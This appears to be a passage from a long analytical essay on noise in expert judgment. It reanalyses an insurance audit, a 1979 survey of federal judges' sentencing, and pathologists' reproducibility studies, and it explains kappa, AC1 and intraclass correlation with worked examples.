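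But the medians and averages are surprisingly consistent. If the judgments were lognormal, a median gap of 55% would imply an average gap of about 61%, and a median of 43% would imply an average of about 49%. The article's averages are 60% and 48%. On this reading, Organisation B would be the underwriters and Organisation A the claims adjusters, and the article would have presented two units as two organisations, perhaps to protect the client.

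Kahneman's remarks don't support that match. In the 2018 conversation he gave 50% for the underwriters and about 58% for the people who assess claims, which reverses the order in the book. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that both figures were about 50%, and told Levitt roughly the same. He was speaking from memory and may have sometimes meant averages and sometimes medians, but switching between them wouldn't reverse the order of the two groups.

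The published figures don't settle the question. Until someone who worked on the audits settles it, it's safer to treat the article and the book as one body of evidence from one team of consultants than as an original finding and its replication.

### The missing data

Outsiders can't check much of this because they don't know which company it was and don't have the individual premiums. Those premiums would show whether a few strange quotes or one badly written case produced much of the disagreement.

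The cost of the noise is even less certain. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting the business it lost through high quotes and the losses on policies it sold too cheaply. In the conversation with Levitt, Kahneman said the company put the cost at "probably over a billion dollars a year". Levitt remembered a figure of about $2 billion for the value of the work. These estimates may cover different parts of the business. Without the calculations behind them, they show only that people inside the company thought the cost was very large.

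Kahneman suggested that a company could estimate the cost of noise by asking what a bias of the same size would cost. The error equation supports this comparison if losses grow with the square of the error, but insurance losses may not. Once a quote is high enough to lose the client, raising it further costs the insurer nothing more, while a quote that is far too low can leave the insurer with a very expensive claim.

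No other insurer appears to have published an independent replication. This is odd, because a company with fifty underwriters could run one in a day, and it could avoid revealing its prices by publishing each premium as a percentage of the average for that case.

The index appears in published work outside insurance. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (2026), seven experts judged the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam that no longer lives there in the wild. Their estimates included the probability of infection and the number of additional birds that would die in the first year. Their best guesses differed on average by 94% for one hazard, the fungus *Aspergillus fumigatus*, and by 151% for another, the parasite *Trichomonas gallinae*. When two estimates are 151% apart on this index, one is about seven times the other.

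The seven experts estimated 20 quantities in two rounds, under a procedure that includes discussion between rounds. Disagreement grew for nine quantities, shrank for seven and stayed the same for four. With so few experts, removing one could substantially change the measured disagreement for any one quantity.

It isn't fair to compare these percentages with the insurer's, which look much better. Suppose one expert puts a bird's chance of dying at 1% and another puts it at 3%. Their relative difference is 100%. If they state the chance of survival instead, they give 99% and 97%, and their relative difference is about 2%, even though they disagree exactly as much as before. The index works well for premiums and payouts, where zero has a natural meaning and people care about proportions. For small probabilities, an audit should also report the gap in percentage points.

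### Agreement on categories

Many professional judgments are categories rather than amounts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether to send someone to prison. Medical researchers have long studied disagreement in such judgments under the names inter-rater reliability (agreement between people) and intra-rater reliability (one person's consistency over time). *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025) connects these older terms with the newer word "noise".

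The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases that two people put in the same category. With more than two people, it is the average over all pairs. In the Polish examination, two candidates picked at random chose the same type of punishment about 39% of the time.

Percent agreement gives credit for luck. Two people who put cases in two categories by tossing coins would agree half the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which measures agreement on categories after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

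kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. Cohen calculated chance agreement from how often each person uses each category.

Suppose two claims adjusters, A and B, each read the same 100 claims and decide whether to pay a claim or investigate it for fraud (the numbers are invented). Nearly all the claims are routine:

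| | B pays | B investigates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| **A investigates** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two adjusters agree on 90 claims out of 100. But each pays 95% of claims, so if they chose at random at those rates, both would pay 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the claims and both would investigate 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or −0.05. The adjusters agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

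If half the claims had looked suspicious, and the adjusters had agreed on 45 to pay and 45 to investigate, their agreement would still be 90%. Chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.80.

Statisticians sometimes call this a paradox and treat it as a defect of kappa. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed an alternative, AC1, which uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement differently. He reasoned that people guess only on the cases they find hard, so two people who nearly always choose the same category probably aren't agreeing by luck. For two categories, his chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of cases the two people put in one category. In the adjusters' table, p is 0.95, chance agreement is 9.5%, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or 0.89. When the categories are evenly split, AC1 equals kappa, at 0.80.

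The same 100 pairs of decisions therefore score −0.05 on kappa and 0.89 on AC1. Which score is the better description depends on the question. An honest customer wants to know how often a different adjuster would have made the same decision, and 90% agreement answers that fairly well. But A and B each flagged five claims as suspicious, and they flagged none of the same ones. That should alarm a manager who wants to catch fraud, and it shows up in kappa but hardly at all in AC1.

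Reporting agreement separately for each category makes the problem obvious. Between them, A and B made 190 decisions to pay, of which 180 (95%) matched. They also made ten decisions to investigate, none of which matched. If an audit report includes the full table, readers can calculate these figures themselves.

Researchers often describe kappa with a 1977 scale that labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". As the adjusters' example shows, a rare category can lower kappa even when the overall rate of agreement stays the same, so comparing these labels between studies is risky unless the mix of cases is similar. Kappa also counts all disagreements equally. If the categories have an order, such as mild, moderate and severe, a weighted version can count larger disagreements more heavily.

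Neither kappa nor AC1 suits an audit with a single case. Kappa compares how often people agree on the same case with how often they would agree if they used each category at the same overall rate but ignored the case. With one case, the two figures are nearly equal, so kappa is about zero however closely people agree. Of the three measures, only percent agreement is worth reporting for the Polish examination.

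### Agreement on scores

When people give numerical scores to several cases, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored:

ICC = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + noise²).

In the invented sentencing table in the first section, the three offences had average sentences of 3, 6 and 9 years, so the variance between cases is 6. The system noise was 2 years, and its square is 4. If the three judges are the whole bench, the ICC is 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.60.

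This version measures absolute agreement, because it counts a judge's general severity as noise. Another version measures consistency and leaves severity out, so pattern noise is the only noise in the denominator and the ICC rises to 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.75. Absolute agreement is the right measure for prison sentences, and consistency is enough when one panel ranks every candidate. A published ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used and whether it describes one person's scores or the average of several people's.

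An ordinary correlation between two people's scores ignores severity too. If one underwriter always quotes twice as much as another, their quotes correlate perfectly, even though the relative difference is 67% on every policy.

The ICC also depends heavily on which cases the organisers choose. Suppose the same three judges had sentenced three offences that were more alike, with average sentences of 5, 6 and 7 years, and had disagreed just as much as before. The variance between cases would be 0.67, and the ICC would drop from 0.60 to 0.14. Organisers can therefore inflate the ICC by including a few trivial cases and a few very serious ones.

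That dependence sometimes helps put the disagreement in proportion. In the 2018 conversation Kahneman said that noise of 50% meant the underwriters "were absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk. The relative difference alone can't support that claim, which depends on how much the insurer's policies differ from one another. If the average quotes for about two thirds of its policies were between a quarter and four times the typical premium, lognormal noise at the audit's level would give an ICC of about 0.85 for the log quotes. One underwriter's quote would still separate large risks from small ones quite well. If two thirds of the policies instead had average quotes within about 25% of the typical premium, the ICC would be about 0.12. A client's premium would then depend much more on which underwriter got the file than on the risk, and Kahneman's remark would be close to the truth.

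## Separating severity, personal pattern and chance

To separate general severity from reactions to particular cases, an audit needs many judgments from each person, and the insurance audit had very few. According to the notes to the book by Kahneman and colleagues, 48 underwriters made 86 judgments of four cases, and 68 claims adjusters made 113 judgments of six cases, which is fewer than two judgments per person. (The 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article also covered four decisions at one organisation and six at another, so it and the book almost certainly describe the same audit.)

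The 1979 survey of federal judges suits this purpose much better, because each judge sentenced sixteen offenders.

### Sixteen offenders on cards

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports the results. Between September and November 1979, professional interviewers visited 264 active district judges, usually in their chambers, for about ninety minutes each. The judges could combine prison time, supervised time and a fine however they liked. They stated the time the offender should actually serve, so parole doesn't complicate the figures. The analysis of the sentences covers 208 of the judges.

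Each card gave seven facts about a bank robbery or a fraud. On one card, an offender aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record had joined a bank robbery led by others. The robbers had seriously injured a victim with a weapon and taken less than $1,000, and the offender had pleaded guilty.

Every fact had two versions, usually very different, which makes 128 possible combinations. The researchers chose sixteen of them so that each version of a fact appeared equally often with each version of the others. For example, half of the robbers and half of the fraudsters were young, so age can't explain why robbers got longer sentences.

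The average prison term was 7.0 years. It ranged from 1 year for the mildest case to 15.3 years for the most serious, and these facts made the following differences:

| Fact | Comparison | Extra prison time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Bank robbery instead of fraud | 66 months |
| Record | 12 arrests and 4 convictions instead of none | 42 months |
| Weapon (robbery only) | Weapon and injury instead of no weapon | 33 months |
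| Criminal organisation (fraud only) | Member instead of non-member | 29 months |
| Money involved | Over $100,000 instead of under $1,000 | 23 months |
| Role | Principal instead of accomplice | 18 months |
| Age | 35 to 64 instead of 18 to 24 | 14 months |
| Conviction | Trial instead of guilty plea | 6 months |

A judge in court would have far more than seven facts. Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might have reduced the disagreement, but they cite earlier research in which people making sentencing and parole decisions relied on only about five factors. Kahneman and colleagues expect more information to increase disagreement, because it gives judges more to disagree about. They also note that the judges saw the cards one after another, which made it easier to be consistent. The survey can't show which view is right, but the Second Circuit judges read full presentence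 reports and still disagreed widely.

### From mean squares to years

Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in prison terms into three parts:

| Source | Share of the variation | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 3,316 |
| Differences between judges' average sentences | 21% | 116 |
| Interaction | 34% | 12 |

The interaction corresponds to the pattern errors in the invented sentencing table in the first section.

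The mean squares, unlike the percentages, can be converted into an amount of noise in years, though Clancy and colleagues did not publish that calculation. A mean square measures variation, but its size also depends on how many sentences go into each average. Each judge's average comes from 16 sentences, so the mean square for judges is 16 times the variance of their averages. That variance is 116 ÷ 16, or 7.25.

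Some of this isn't general severity. Even if all the judges were equally severe, their particular reactions to sixteen cases wouldn't cancel exactly, and their averages would differ a little. The interaction accounts for 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75, of the variance in the averages. Subtracting it leaves 6.5, so

level noise = √((116 − 12) ÷ 16) = √6.5, or about 2.5 years.

The interaction mean square needs no correction, because it already describes single sentences:

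pattern noise, including occasion noise = √12, or about 3.5 years.

Adding the squares gives

system noise = √(6.5 + 12) = √18.5, or about 4.3 years.

In a survey where the average sentence was 7.0 years, two randomly chosen judges would differ by an average of 4.9 years over the same offender if the sentences followed a normal curve.

On these figures, differences in the judges' general severity account for only about a third of the squared system noise. Making all the judges equally severe on average would reduce system noise from 4.3 years to 3.5. This fits the Second Circuit study, in which few judges were consistently severe.

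BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes more recent research with a similar result. Judges often departed from their usual strictness, but those who voted for a tough sentence were still stricter on average than those who didn't. These departures largely cancelled out, so they caused little bias in the statistical methods that researchers use to study bail reform. That averaging doesn't help a defendant who gets an unexpectedly harsh sentence from a normally lenient judge.

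The division between severity and pattern also depends on the assumption that a severe judge adds the same number of years to every sentence. Kahneman and colleagues think it more likely that severity adds a percentage, and they are probably right. A judge who is 2.5 years above the average of 7.0 gives sentences about 36% longer than normal. If the judge adds that percentage to every sentence, a one-year sentence grows by about four months and a 15.3-year sentence by about five and a half years. The calculation counts the differences between these increases and a constant 2.5 years as pattern noise.

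A rough correction moves about 2 of the 12 units of interaction variance to severity. Severity would then account for about 8.6 units, and personal pattern, together with any occasion noise, would account for about 9.9. Total noise would stay at 4.3 years.

### Why the book gives a lower figure

Kahneman and colleagues use the same survey but report system noise of 3.4 years, with level noise and pattern noise of about 2.4 years each. They explain their method in the book's notes.

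Kahneman and colleagues took the published 45% to cover only the separate effects of the facts on the cards, but facts can also matter in combination. Accomplices who pleaded guilty got an average of 5.6 years, compared with 6.7 for those convicted at trial, while principals who pleaded guilty got slightly more than those who went to trial, 8.0 years against 7.6. Such combinations are real differences between cases, so Kahneman and colleagues moved 11 percentage points from the interaction to the cases, making the shares 56% for cases, 21% for judges and 23% for the interaction.

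The variance of the sixteen average sentences was 15. This is 56% of the total variance, so the total is about 26.8. The other 44%, or 11.8, is noise, and its square root is 3.4 years.

They were right to count combinations of facts as part of the case, but the published figure for cases appears to include them already. This is easy to miss because Clancy and colleagues describe the interaction as including those combinations, but their numbers don't fit that description. The sum of squares for cases is 49,735, and dividing it by the mean square of 3,316 gives 15, the number of independent comparisons among sixteen cases. The separate effects in the table of facts above would account for only eight of these.

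The book's own variance of 15 is further evidence. It comes from the average sentence in each case, so it must include the effects of combinations. The published sum of squares gives the same variance, since 49,735 divided by all 3,328 sentences is 14.9. A variance of 15 is therefore 45% of the total, not 56%. Dividing 15 by 0.45 gives a total variance of about 33. Subtracting 15 leaves about 18 for noise, and its square root is again about 4.3 years.

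Combinations of facts also seem to account for much less than 11% of the total variation. The separate effects of the eight facts account for about 14.1 of the 14.9, which leaves less than 1, or between 2% and 3% of the total variation, for all the combinations.

So the book probably understates the noise by counting part of it as a difference between cases. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from pattern noise, which rises from 2.4 years to 3.5, while level noise hardly changes. This is a reconstruction from published tables, and someone with the 3,328 individual sentences could check it in minutes. Until then, 4.3 years is the better estimate of the total noise.

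### How much one sentence reveals about the case

The reliability of one judge is the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation, so it needs the variance between cases as well as the noise. Each case average comes from 208 sentences, so

case variance = (3,316 − 12) ÷ 208, or 15.9.

The reliability of one judge is then

15.9 ÷ (15.9 + 18.5), or about 0.46.

If a different judge, picked at random, had sentenced each offender, slightly more than half the variance in the sentences would have come from the judges. Suppose one of them gives an offender 12 years, which is 5 years above the overall average of 7. With nothing else to go on, the best estimate of the average sentence all the judges would give that offender is 7 + (0.46 × 5), or 9.3 years. The other 2.7 years probably reflect the choice of judge.

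Even the reliability of 0.46 is inflated, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme facts, such as no record or four convictions. This made the effect of each fact easier to measure, but widely spaced cases raise any intraclass correlation.

If the sixteen cases were less extreme, with each average sentence half as far from 7.0 years, the case variance would drop to a quarter, about 4. If the judges still disagreed as much as before, the noise would remain 4.3 years, but the reliability would be 4 ÷ (4 + 18.5), or 0.18.

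The choice of two very different crimes has a similar effect. Bank robbers got an average of 9.75 years and fraudsters 4.25, and this gap produced about half of the case variance. If a court handled only one of these crimes and the noise stayed the same, the reliability would be about 0.3. Judges might disagree less about moderate cases than about the most serious ones, so the reliability might not fall quite this far.

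An audit that reports reliability also needs to report the noise in years or dollars, because judges who can tell a minor fraud from an armed robbery can still give a defendant an extra four years in prison.

### One answer per case

Each judge sentenced each offender only once, so the interaction also contains occasion noise. The judges would have to sentence the same offenders again on another day to separate that noise out completely.

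Each sentence a judge gave in Clancy and colleagues' survey already includes whatever effect the moment had on it, although the survey can't measure that effect separately. Adding occasion noise to the 4.3 years would therefore count it twice. Clancy and colleagues aren't quite right to say that the survey probably understates disparity because it doesn't measure how a judge's sentences change over time.

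The design does allow a partial separation, because each fact appeared on several cards. A judge who was particularly hard on robbers had eight chances to show it. Sixteen cases allow fifteen independent comparisons within each judge's sentences, such as robbery against fraud. If the interaction were pure chance, each comparison would pick up about a fifteenth of its 34%, or 2.3% of all the variation. Clancy and colleagues published the actual figures for six facts:

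| Judges differed in how they responded to | Share of all variation in prison time |
|---|---|
| Offence | 11.7% |
| Offender's record | 4.8% |
| Money involved | 2.3% |
| Offender's age | 1.5% |
| Offender's role | 1.5% |
| Guilty plea or trial | 1.0% |

The figure for the offence is five times what chance would produce. Some of it may come from severe judges lengthening every sentence by a percentage, which adds more time for robbery because robbers got longer sentences, but that would explain less than a third of it. Most of it must reflect real differences in how seriously judges took robbery compared with fraud. The figure for the offender's record is also clearly too large for chance. Excluding these two lowers the chance level for the remaining comparisons to about 1.3%, which puts the figure for the money involved slightly above chance. The figures for age, role and plea are close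 to the chance level.

Clancy and colleagues conclude that judges disagree in patterned ways about particular facts and that disparity isn't simply random. The evidence is strong for the offence and the offender's record, but weak for age, role and plea.

Removing the judges' differing responses to offence, record and money leaves an interaction variance of about 6.8, or a standard deviation of 2.6 years. Case-by-case occasion noise could have contributed roughly this much at most, and only if judges had no other stable reactions to the cases. On this estimate, at least 5 of the 12 units of interaction variance came from judges' personal patterns, and up to 7 may have been chance.

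This calculation would miss some effects of the day. A judge who had just dealt with a violent robbery might be unusually hard on all eight robbers that day, and this would look like the judge's settled view of robbery.

Kahneman and colleagues assume that the judges' patterns were stable attitudes. They call this assumption optimistic, but argue that such experienced judges would have had fixed ideas about offences and offenders. Clancy and colleagues found some evidence for it. Later in the interview, judges rated how much each fact should affect a sentence, and their ratings correlated strongly with the effects on the sentences they had given, in some cases above 0.9. But the judges gave both sets of answers within about ninety minutes, and people like to appear consistent, so the correlations don't show whether the judges would have answered the same way a month later.

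### Different goals for the same offender

After the sentencing task, interviewers asked the judges what they had mainly hoped to achieve in four of the sixteen cases. The judges chose from five goals: rehabilitation, retribution, general deterrence (discouraging other people from committing the crime), special deterrence (discouraging this offender from doing it again) and incapacitation (keeping the offender where he can't commit more crimes).

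Judges chose general deterrence most often (33% of answers) and retribution least often (11%). But they often chose different goals for the same offender. One card described a young man with four convictions who had led a fraud involving less than $1,000 and been convicted at trial. Of the 56 judges who gave a goal for him, 24% chose special deterrence, 20% each chose general deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation, and 16% chose retribution. Two of these judges picked at random would have named the same goal about one time in five, which is what we would expect if they had chosen among the five goals at random.

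Clancy and colleagues write that a majority of judges agreed on a goal in only three cases, and that the goal in all three was general deterrence. Their table contains a fourth case, in which 55% chose rehabilitation for a young first offender who had committed a small fraud. Even in these four cases, nearly half of the judges chose a different goal.

The judges' goals were also related to the sentences they gave. In eight of the sixteen cases, judges who wanted to incapacitate the offender gave significantly longer prison terms, while those who hoped for rehabilitation tended to give shorter ones and more supervised time. Clancy and colleagues used a loose threshold for significance, counting differences that would arise by chance up to one time in five, so about three of the sixteen cases would pass by chance alone. Eight is still more than chance would suggest, and the direction of the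 differences was fairly consistent.

It is less clear that the goals *caused* the sentences. The judges named their goals afterwards, so a judge who had just given a twelve-year sentence may have looked for a goal that justified it. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An audit could reduce it by asking half of the participants for their goal before they choose a sentence and checking whether the answers change.

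In a subsample of 116 judges, attitudes, background and region together accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Judges who thought incapacitation was important gave longer sentences, as did those who believed the system succeeded in rehabilitating people. Southern judges were more severe than others, and conservative judges were more severe than liberal ones.

The 40% refers only to differences between judges' averages, which made up about a fifth of all the variation in prison time. The researchers also tried roughly twenty possible explanations on 116 people, and twenty irrelevant variables would be expected to "explain" about 17% of the variation in a group that small.

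### Different ideas of a severe sentence

Two judges can also agree on how serious a crime is and still choose different punishments, because they disagree on how severe a given punishment is. One may consider two years of supervision a serious burden, while another hardly counts it as punishment.

Prison terms depended heavily on the case, but supervised time and fines depended on it much less. Differences between cases accounted for 1% of the variation in supervised time, while differences between judges' averages accounted for 55%. For fines, the figures were 4% and 38%. Part of the difference between judges is harmless, since one judge may use supervision where another would use a fine, and the two sentences could be about equally severe overall.

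To compare whole sentences, Clancy and colleagues asked the judges to rate nine combinations of prison, supervision and fine on a seven-point scale from extremely lenient to extremely severe. One combination was 25 years in prison followed by two years of supervision, with no fine. Some judges found it difficult to rate the combinations without knowing the crime. The researchers worked out from the ratings how each judge weighed the three kinds of punishment, and used these weights to give every sentence a single severity score.

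On this combined measure, differences between judges accounted for 65% of the variation and differences between cases for only 20%. In a further analysis, the researchers attributed 39% of the variation to judges' different perceptions of severity and 16% to how harsh their sentences actually were.

These percentages sound worse than the results for prison time, but they are based on scores that place each sentence on the judge's own scale of severity. Suppose two judges both give every offender five years, and one considers five years extremely severe while the other considers it moderate. Their scores would be far apart, although every offender would serve the same time. The 65% therefore doesn't measure unequal treatment. It shows that judges who use the same word, "severe", may have very different sentences in mind, and that two judges who give the same sentence may disagree about the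 case.

### Error or disagreement about values

Kahneman and colleagues write that the variation in judges' average severity "has nothing to do with justice". Their argument is strongest from the defendant's point of view, since nothing about the crime determines whether the judge believes in rehabilitation or incapacitation. Each philosophy may be reasonable, but it is hard to defend a system that picks between them at random and so adds or removes years of someone's sentence. Clancy and colleagues similarly think that judges already follow guidelines of their own making, which would be fine if every judge's guidelines were the same.

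One objection to calling this error is that an error requires a right answer. Kahneman and colleagues treat the average of the 208 sentences as the just one, but they concede that the average may be unjust and that a judge who departs from it may be correcting an injustice. If the law allows several goals and doesn't rank them, a judge who puts rehabilitation first is disagreeing with her colleagues about what prison is for, not misreading the case description or miscalculating.

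On this view, averaging the judges' answers may not help either. Suppose half the judges would give an offender one year, because they think a longer term would ruin his chances of reform, and the other half would give him eleven years to protect the public. The average, six years, is much too long for the first group and much too short for the second. By contrast, when underwriters disagree about the cost of a risk, the average is at least an estimate of a cost that will eventually be known.

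Neither view applies to all of the 4.3 years. Nobody defends occasion noise on principle, because a judge who would have given a different sentence on another day isn't expressing a different philosophy. The disagreement about robbery and fraud looks much more like a dispute about values. It was large and consistent across cards, and Clancy and colleagues attribute it to different views of common crime and white-collar crime. General severity is harder to classify, because it was associated with the judges' beliefs about punishment but also with the region where they worked.

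The distinction affects what an organisation should do. More careful reading might reduce careless mistakes, but it won't settle whether fraud deserves prison, which someone with authority has to decide. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe sentencing guidelines as replacing an order created by each judge with one created by a commission.

An experiment could show how much of the disagreement comes from goals. Researchers would tell half of the judges which goal to pursue for each offender, let the other half choose, and compare the spread of sentences in the two groups. If the spread were nearly as wide among the judges who were given a goal, differences in goals would explain little of the disagreement. The 1979 survey let every judge choose, so its data don't allow this comparison.

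## Checking judgments against a reference diagnosis and a second reading

The 1979 survey couldn't show whether a sentence was wrong, or whether the judge would have given the same one a month later. Medical researchers have tested both accuracy and consistency in pathologists, who diagnose disease by looking at tissue under a microscope. Many pathologists can read the same biopsy slide, and each can read it again months later without being told it is a repeat. Researchers can also ask a panel of experts for a reference diagnosis and score the other pathologists' readings against it.

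### 115 pathologists and 240 breast biopsies

Between November 2011 and May 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy. The researchers had drawn the set at random from more than 19,000 biopsies in New Hampshire and Vermont, with extra cases of the harder diagnoses. The pathologists worked alone, took as long as they liked, and knew only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. The researchers gave them no standard definitions and asked them to read the slides as they would at work.

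Three internationally recognised specialists set the reference diagnoses. They read all 240 cases separately, then settled their disagreements in four day-long meetings.

The diagnoses fell into four categories, starting with the mildest: benign without atypia, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive carcinoma. Atypia is an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells that isn't cancer but raises the risk of it. In DCIS, the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and in invasive carcinoma they have spread into the surrounding tissue.

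| Panel's diagnosis | Cases | Readings | Same category | More serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 72 | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 73 | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 23 | 663 | 96% | – | 4% |

The pathologists agreed with the panel in 75.3% of readings. They almost always recognised invasive cancer, but they agreed with the panel on fewer than half of the atypia readings. Atypia is the diagnosis in 4% to 10% of US breast biopsies, which affects roughly 64,000 to 160,000 women a year. A woman whose pathologist misses it may go without extra monitoring, while one whose pathologist calls it DCIS may have surgery or radiation she doesn't need.

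The disagreements were spread widely across pathologists and slides. Experience helped a little, unlike in the insurance audit. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Agreement was 81% for pathologists with a primary academic post and 74% for those with no academic affiliation. Some of that difference could come from academics sharing the panel's conventions rather than seeing more in the slide.

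### Two boundaries instead of one

The pattern in the table arises partly because the categories impose boundaries on breast tissue that varies continuously from normal to malignant. Pathologists can misread an atypia slide as either less or more severe than it is, but they can misread a benign slide only as more severe.

As an invented example, suppose abnormality ran from 0 to 100, with category boundaries at 40 and 60, and the noise in each reading was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A slide with a true value of 50 would be placed in the middle category 68% of the time, and a slide at 20 would be placed in the lowest category 98% of the time. Two independent readings would agree on the category about 52% of the time for the first slide and about 96% of the time for the second, although the noise is the same.

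The low figure for atypia shows that the category assigned to those slides, which determines the treatment, depends heavily on who reads them. It doesn't prove that pathologists see those slides less consistently than other slides.

The overall figure of 75.3% depends as much on the choice of slides as on the pathologists. It would have been about 87% without the atypia cases and 48% with only atypia cases.

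### The same skin biopsies, eight months later

Joann Elmore, a physician and researcher, once had a skin biopsy that three pathologists interpreted differently, with diagnoses from benign to invasive melanoma. That experience prompted a larger study by several of the researchers who had worked on the breast biopsies. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 pathologists in ten US states each read slides from 48 of 240 cases, which included moles, melanomas and growths in between.

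Pathologists used an average of ten different diagnostic terms per slide, and one slide received 18 terms from 36 pathologists. Many of those terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes. Class I needs no further treatment. Classes II to IV call for progressively wider removal of the surrounding skin, and class V may also call for a lymph node biopsy and drugs.

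At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists reread either all 48 of their cases or 36 of them, in a new order. Nobody told them they had seen the slides before.

| Class | Example | Agreed with the panel | Same pathologist, months later | Another pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% | 45% |
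| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% | 46% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% | 77% |
| **All** | | **52%** | **67%** | **55%** |

The first column of percentages groups slides by the panel's class, and the other two group them by the class given in the first reading. This explains how pathologists could agree with the panel on 92% of class I slides but repeat only 77% of their own class I readings. They put slides in class I 2,618 times, but the panel had agreed in only 862 of those readings. The panel considered the rest of the slides more serious, and many of those must have been close to a boundary between classes.

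Some of the reversals were large. Of 1,031 readings in class V, the most dangerous kind of melanoma, the same pathologists later moved 30 (3%) to class I or II, which cover moles that need little or no treatment.

### How much of the noise is occasion noise

If we number the classes from 1 to 5, we can calculate the kind of noise figure used in the earlier sections from these readings. The average squared difference between two independent readings of one slide is twice the variance, so halving it gives the squared noise. Elmore and colleagues didn't publish this calculation, but their counts are detailed enough for it.

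Between different pathologists, the average squared gap was 1.22, which gives a squared system noise of 0.61. Between two readings by the same pathologist, it was 0.79, which gives a squared occasion noise of 0.40. The difference, 0.21, comes from lasting differences between pathologists:

system noise² = occasion noise² + lasting differences², or 0.61 = 0.40 + 0.21.

System noise had a standard deviation of 0.78 of a class, occasion noise 0.63, and the lasting differences between pathologists 0.46. Occasion noise therefore made up about two thirds of the squared system noise, and that share would remain even if one pathologist read every slide.

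The calculation treats every step between classes as equally large. Counting only whether two readings matched avoids that assumption and raises the share due to occasion noise. Pathologists disagreed with their own earlier readings 33% of the time and with each other 45% of the time, so occasion noise accounts for nearly three quarters of the disagreement between pathologists.

The repeat readings have some weaknesses. The 118 pathologists weren't a random sample of the 187. Remembering a slide would have made a pathologist look too consistent, and a change in standards over the months between readings would have made them look less consistent than they are from one day to the next. One of the five slide sets went missing in shipment, so 11 pathologists reread a back-up set cut from adjacent tissue. Excluding those 11 only changed the rate of agreement from 66.9% to 67.1%.

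Even allowing for these problems, occasion noise appears to matter more for the pathologists than it did for the judges. In the sentencing survey, chance could explain at most about 7 of the 18.5 units of squared noise, although that calculation might have missed the effect of a mood that lasted through the interview. Perhaps a judge's view of robbery is more stable than a pathologist's view of a borderline cell, but the tasks are too different to support a firmer conclusion.

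Repeat readings of the breast biopsies gave similar results. Forty-nine pathologists read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart:

| Breast diagnosis | Same pathologist | Another pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 92% | 89% |

For atypia, going back to the same pathologist was only slightly more likely to confirm the diagnosis than going to a different one.

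Separating the lasting differences into level noise and pattern noise would require each pathologist's individual readings. *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* shows some sign of level noise. Nine breast pathologists from several countries graded the same slides on a three-point scale, and some tended to give low grades and others high ones. Combining the two lower grades reduced the variation only slightly.

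Medicine still has little research that divides noise the way the sentencing survey allows. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* says that nobody has yet systematically evaluated noise in medical decisions. It uses two categories, intra-rater and inter-rater reliability, which don't separate level noise from pattern noise. Its claim gives slightly too little credit to the pathologists' studies, which measured both kinds of reliability on a large scale without using the word "noise".

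### The panel is also making a judgment

Accuracy here means agreement with three specialists, who sometimes disagreed with each other. In the breast study, their separate first diagnoses were unanimous for 180 of the 240 cases, or 75%. On average, a specialist's first diagnosis matched the final reference 90% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia. Both figures are inflated because the specialists helped write the reference.

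One slide showed mostly ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) with a tiny area of invasion. Two of the three specialists missed the invasion at first, and the panel confirmed it only when they met to discuss the slide. If their later agreement was right, a majority vote on the first readings would have recorded the wrong diagnosis.

That assumption is hard to test. The breast researchers concede that they have no evidence that the panel's categories predict what happens to patients better than the participants' categories. They replaced the reference in the 17 cases where panel members had initially disagreed and the panel's final answer differed from the participants' most common one. The overall results hardly changed, which is reassuring about those 17 cases, but the other 223 were still judged against the panel's diagnoses.

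In the skin study, the choice of reference matters more. The pathologists chose a less serious class than the panel in 42% of readings and a more serious one in 6%. Either ordinary pathologists underrate these growths or the panel's three specialists overrate them, and we can't tell which from the slides. The pathologists also agreed with one another slightly more often (55%) than with the panel (52%).

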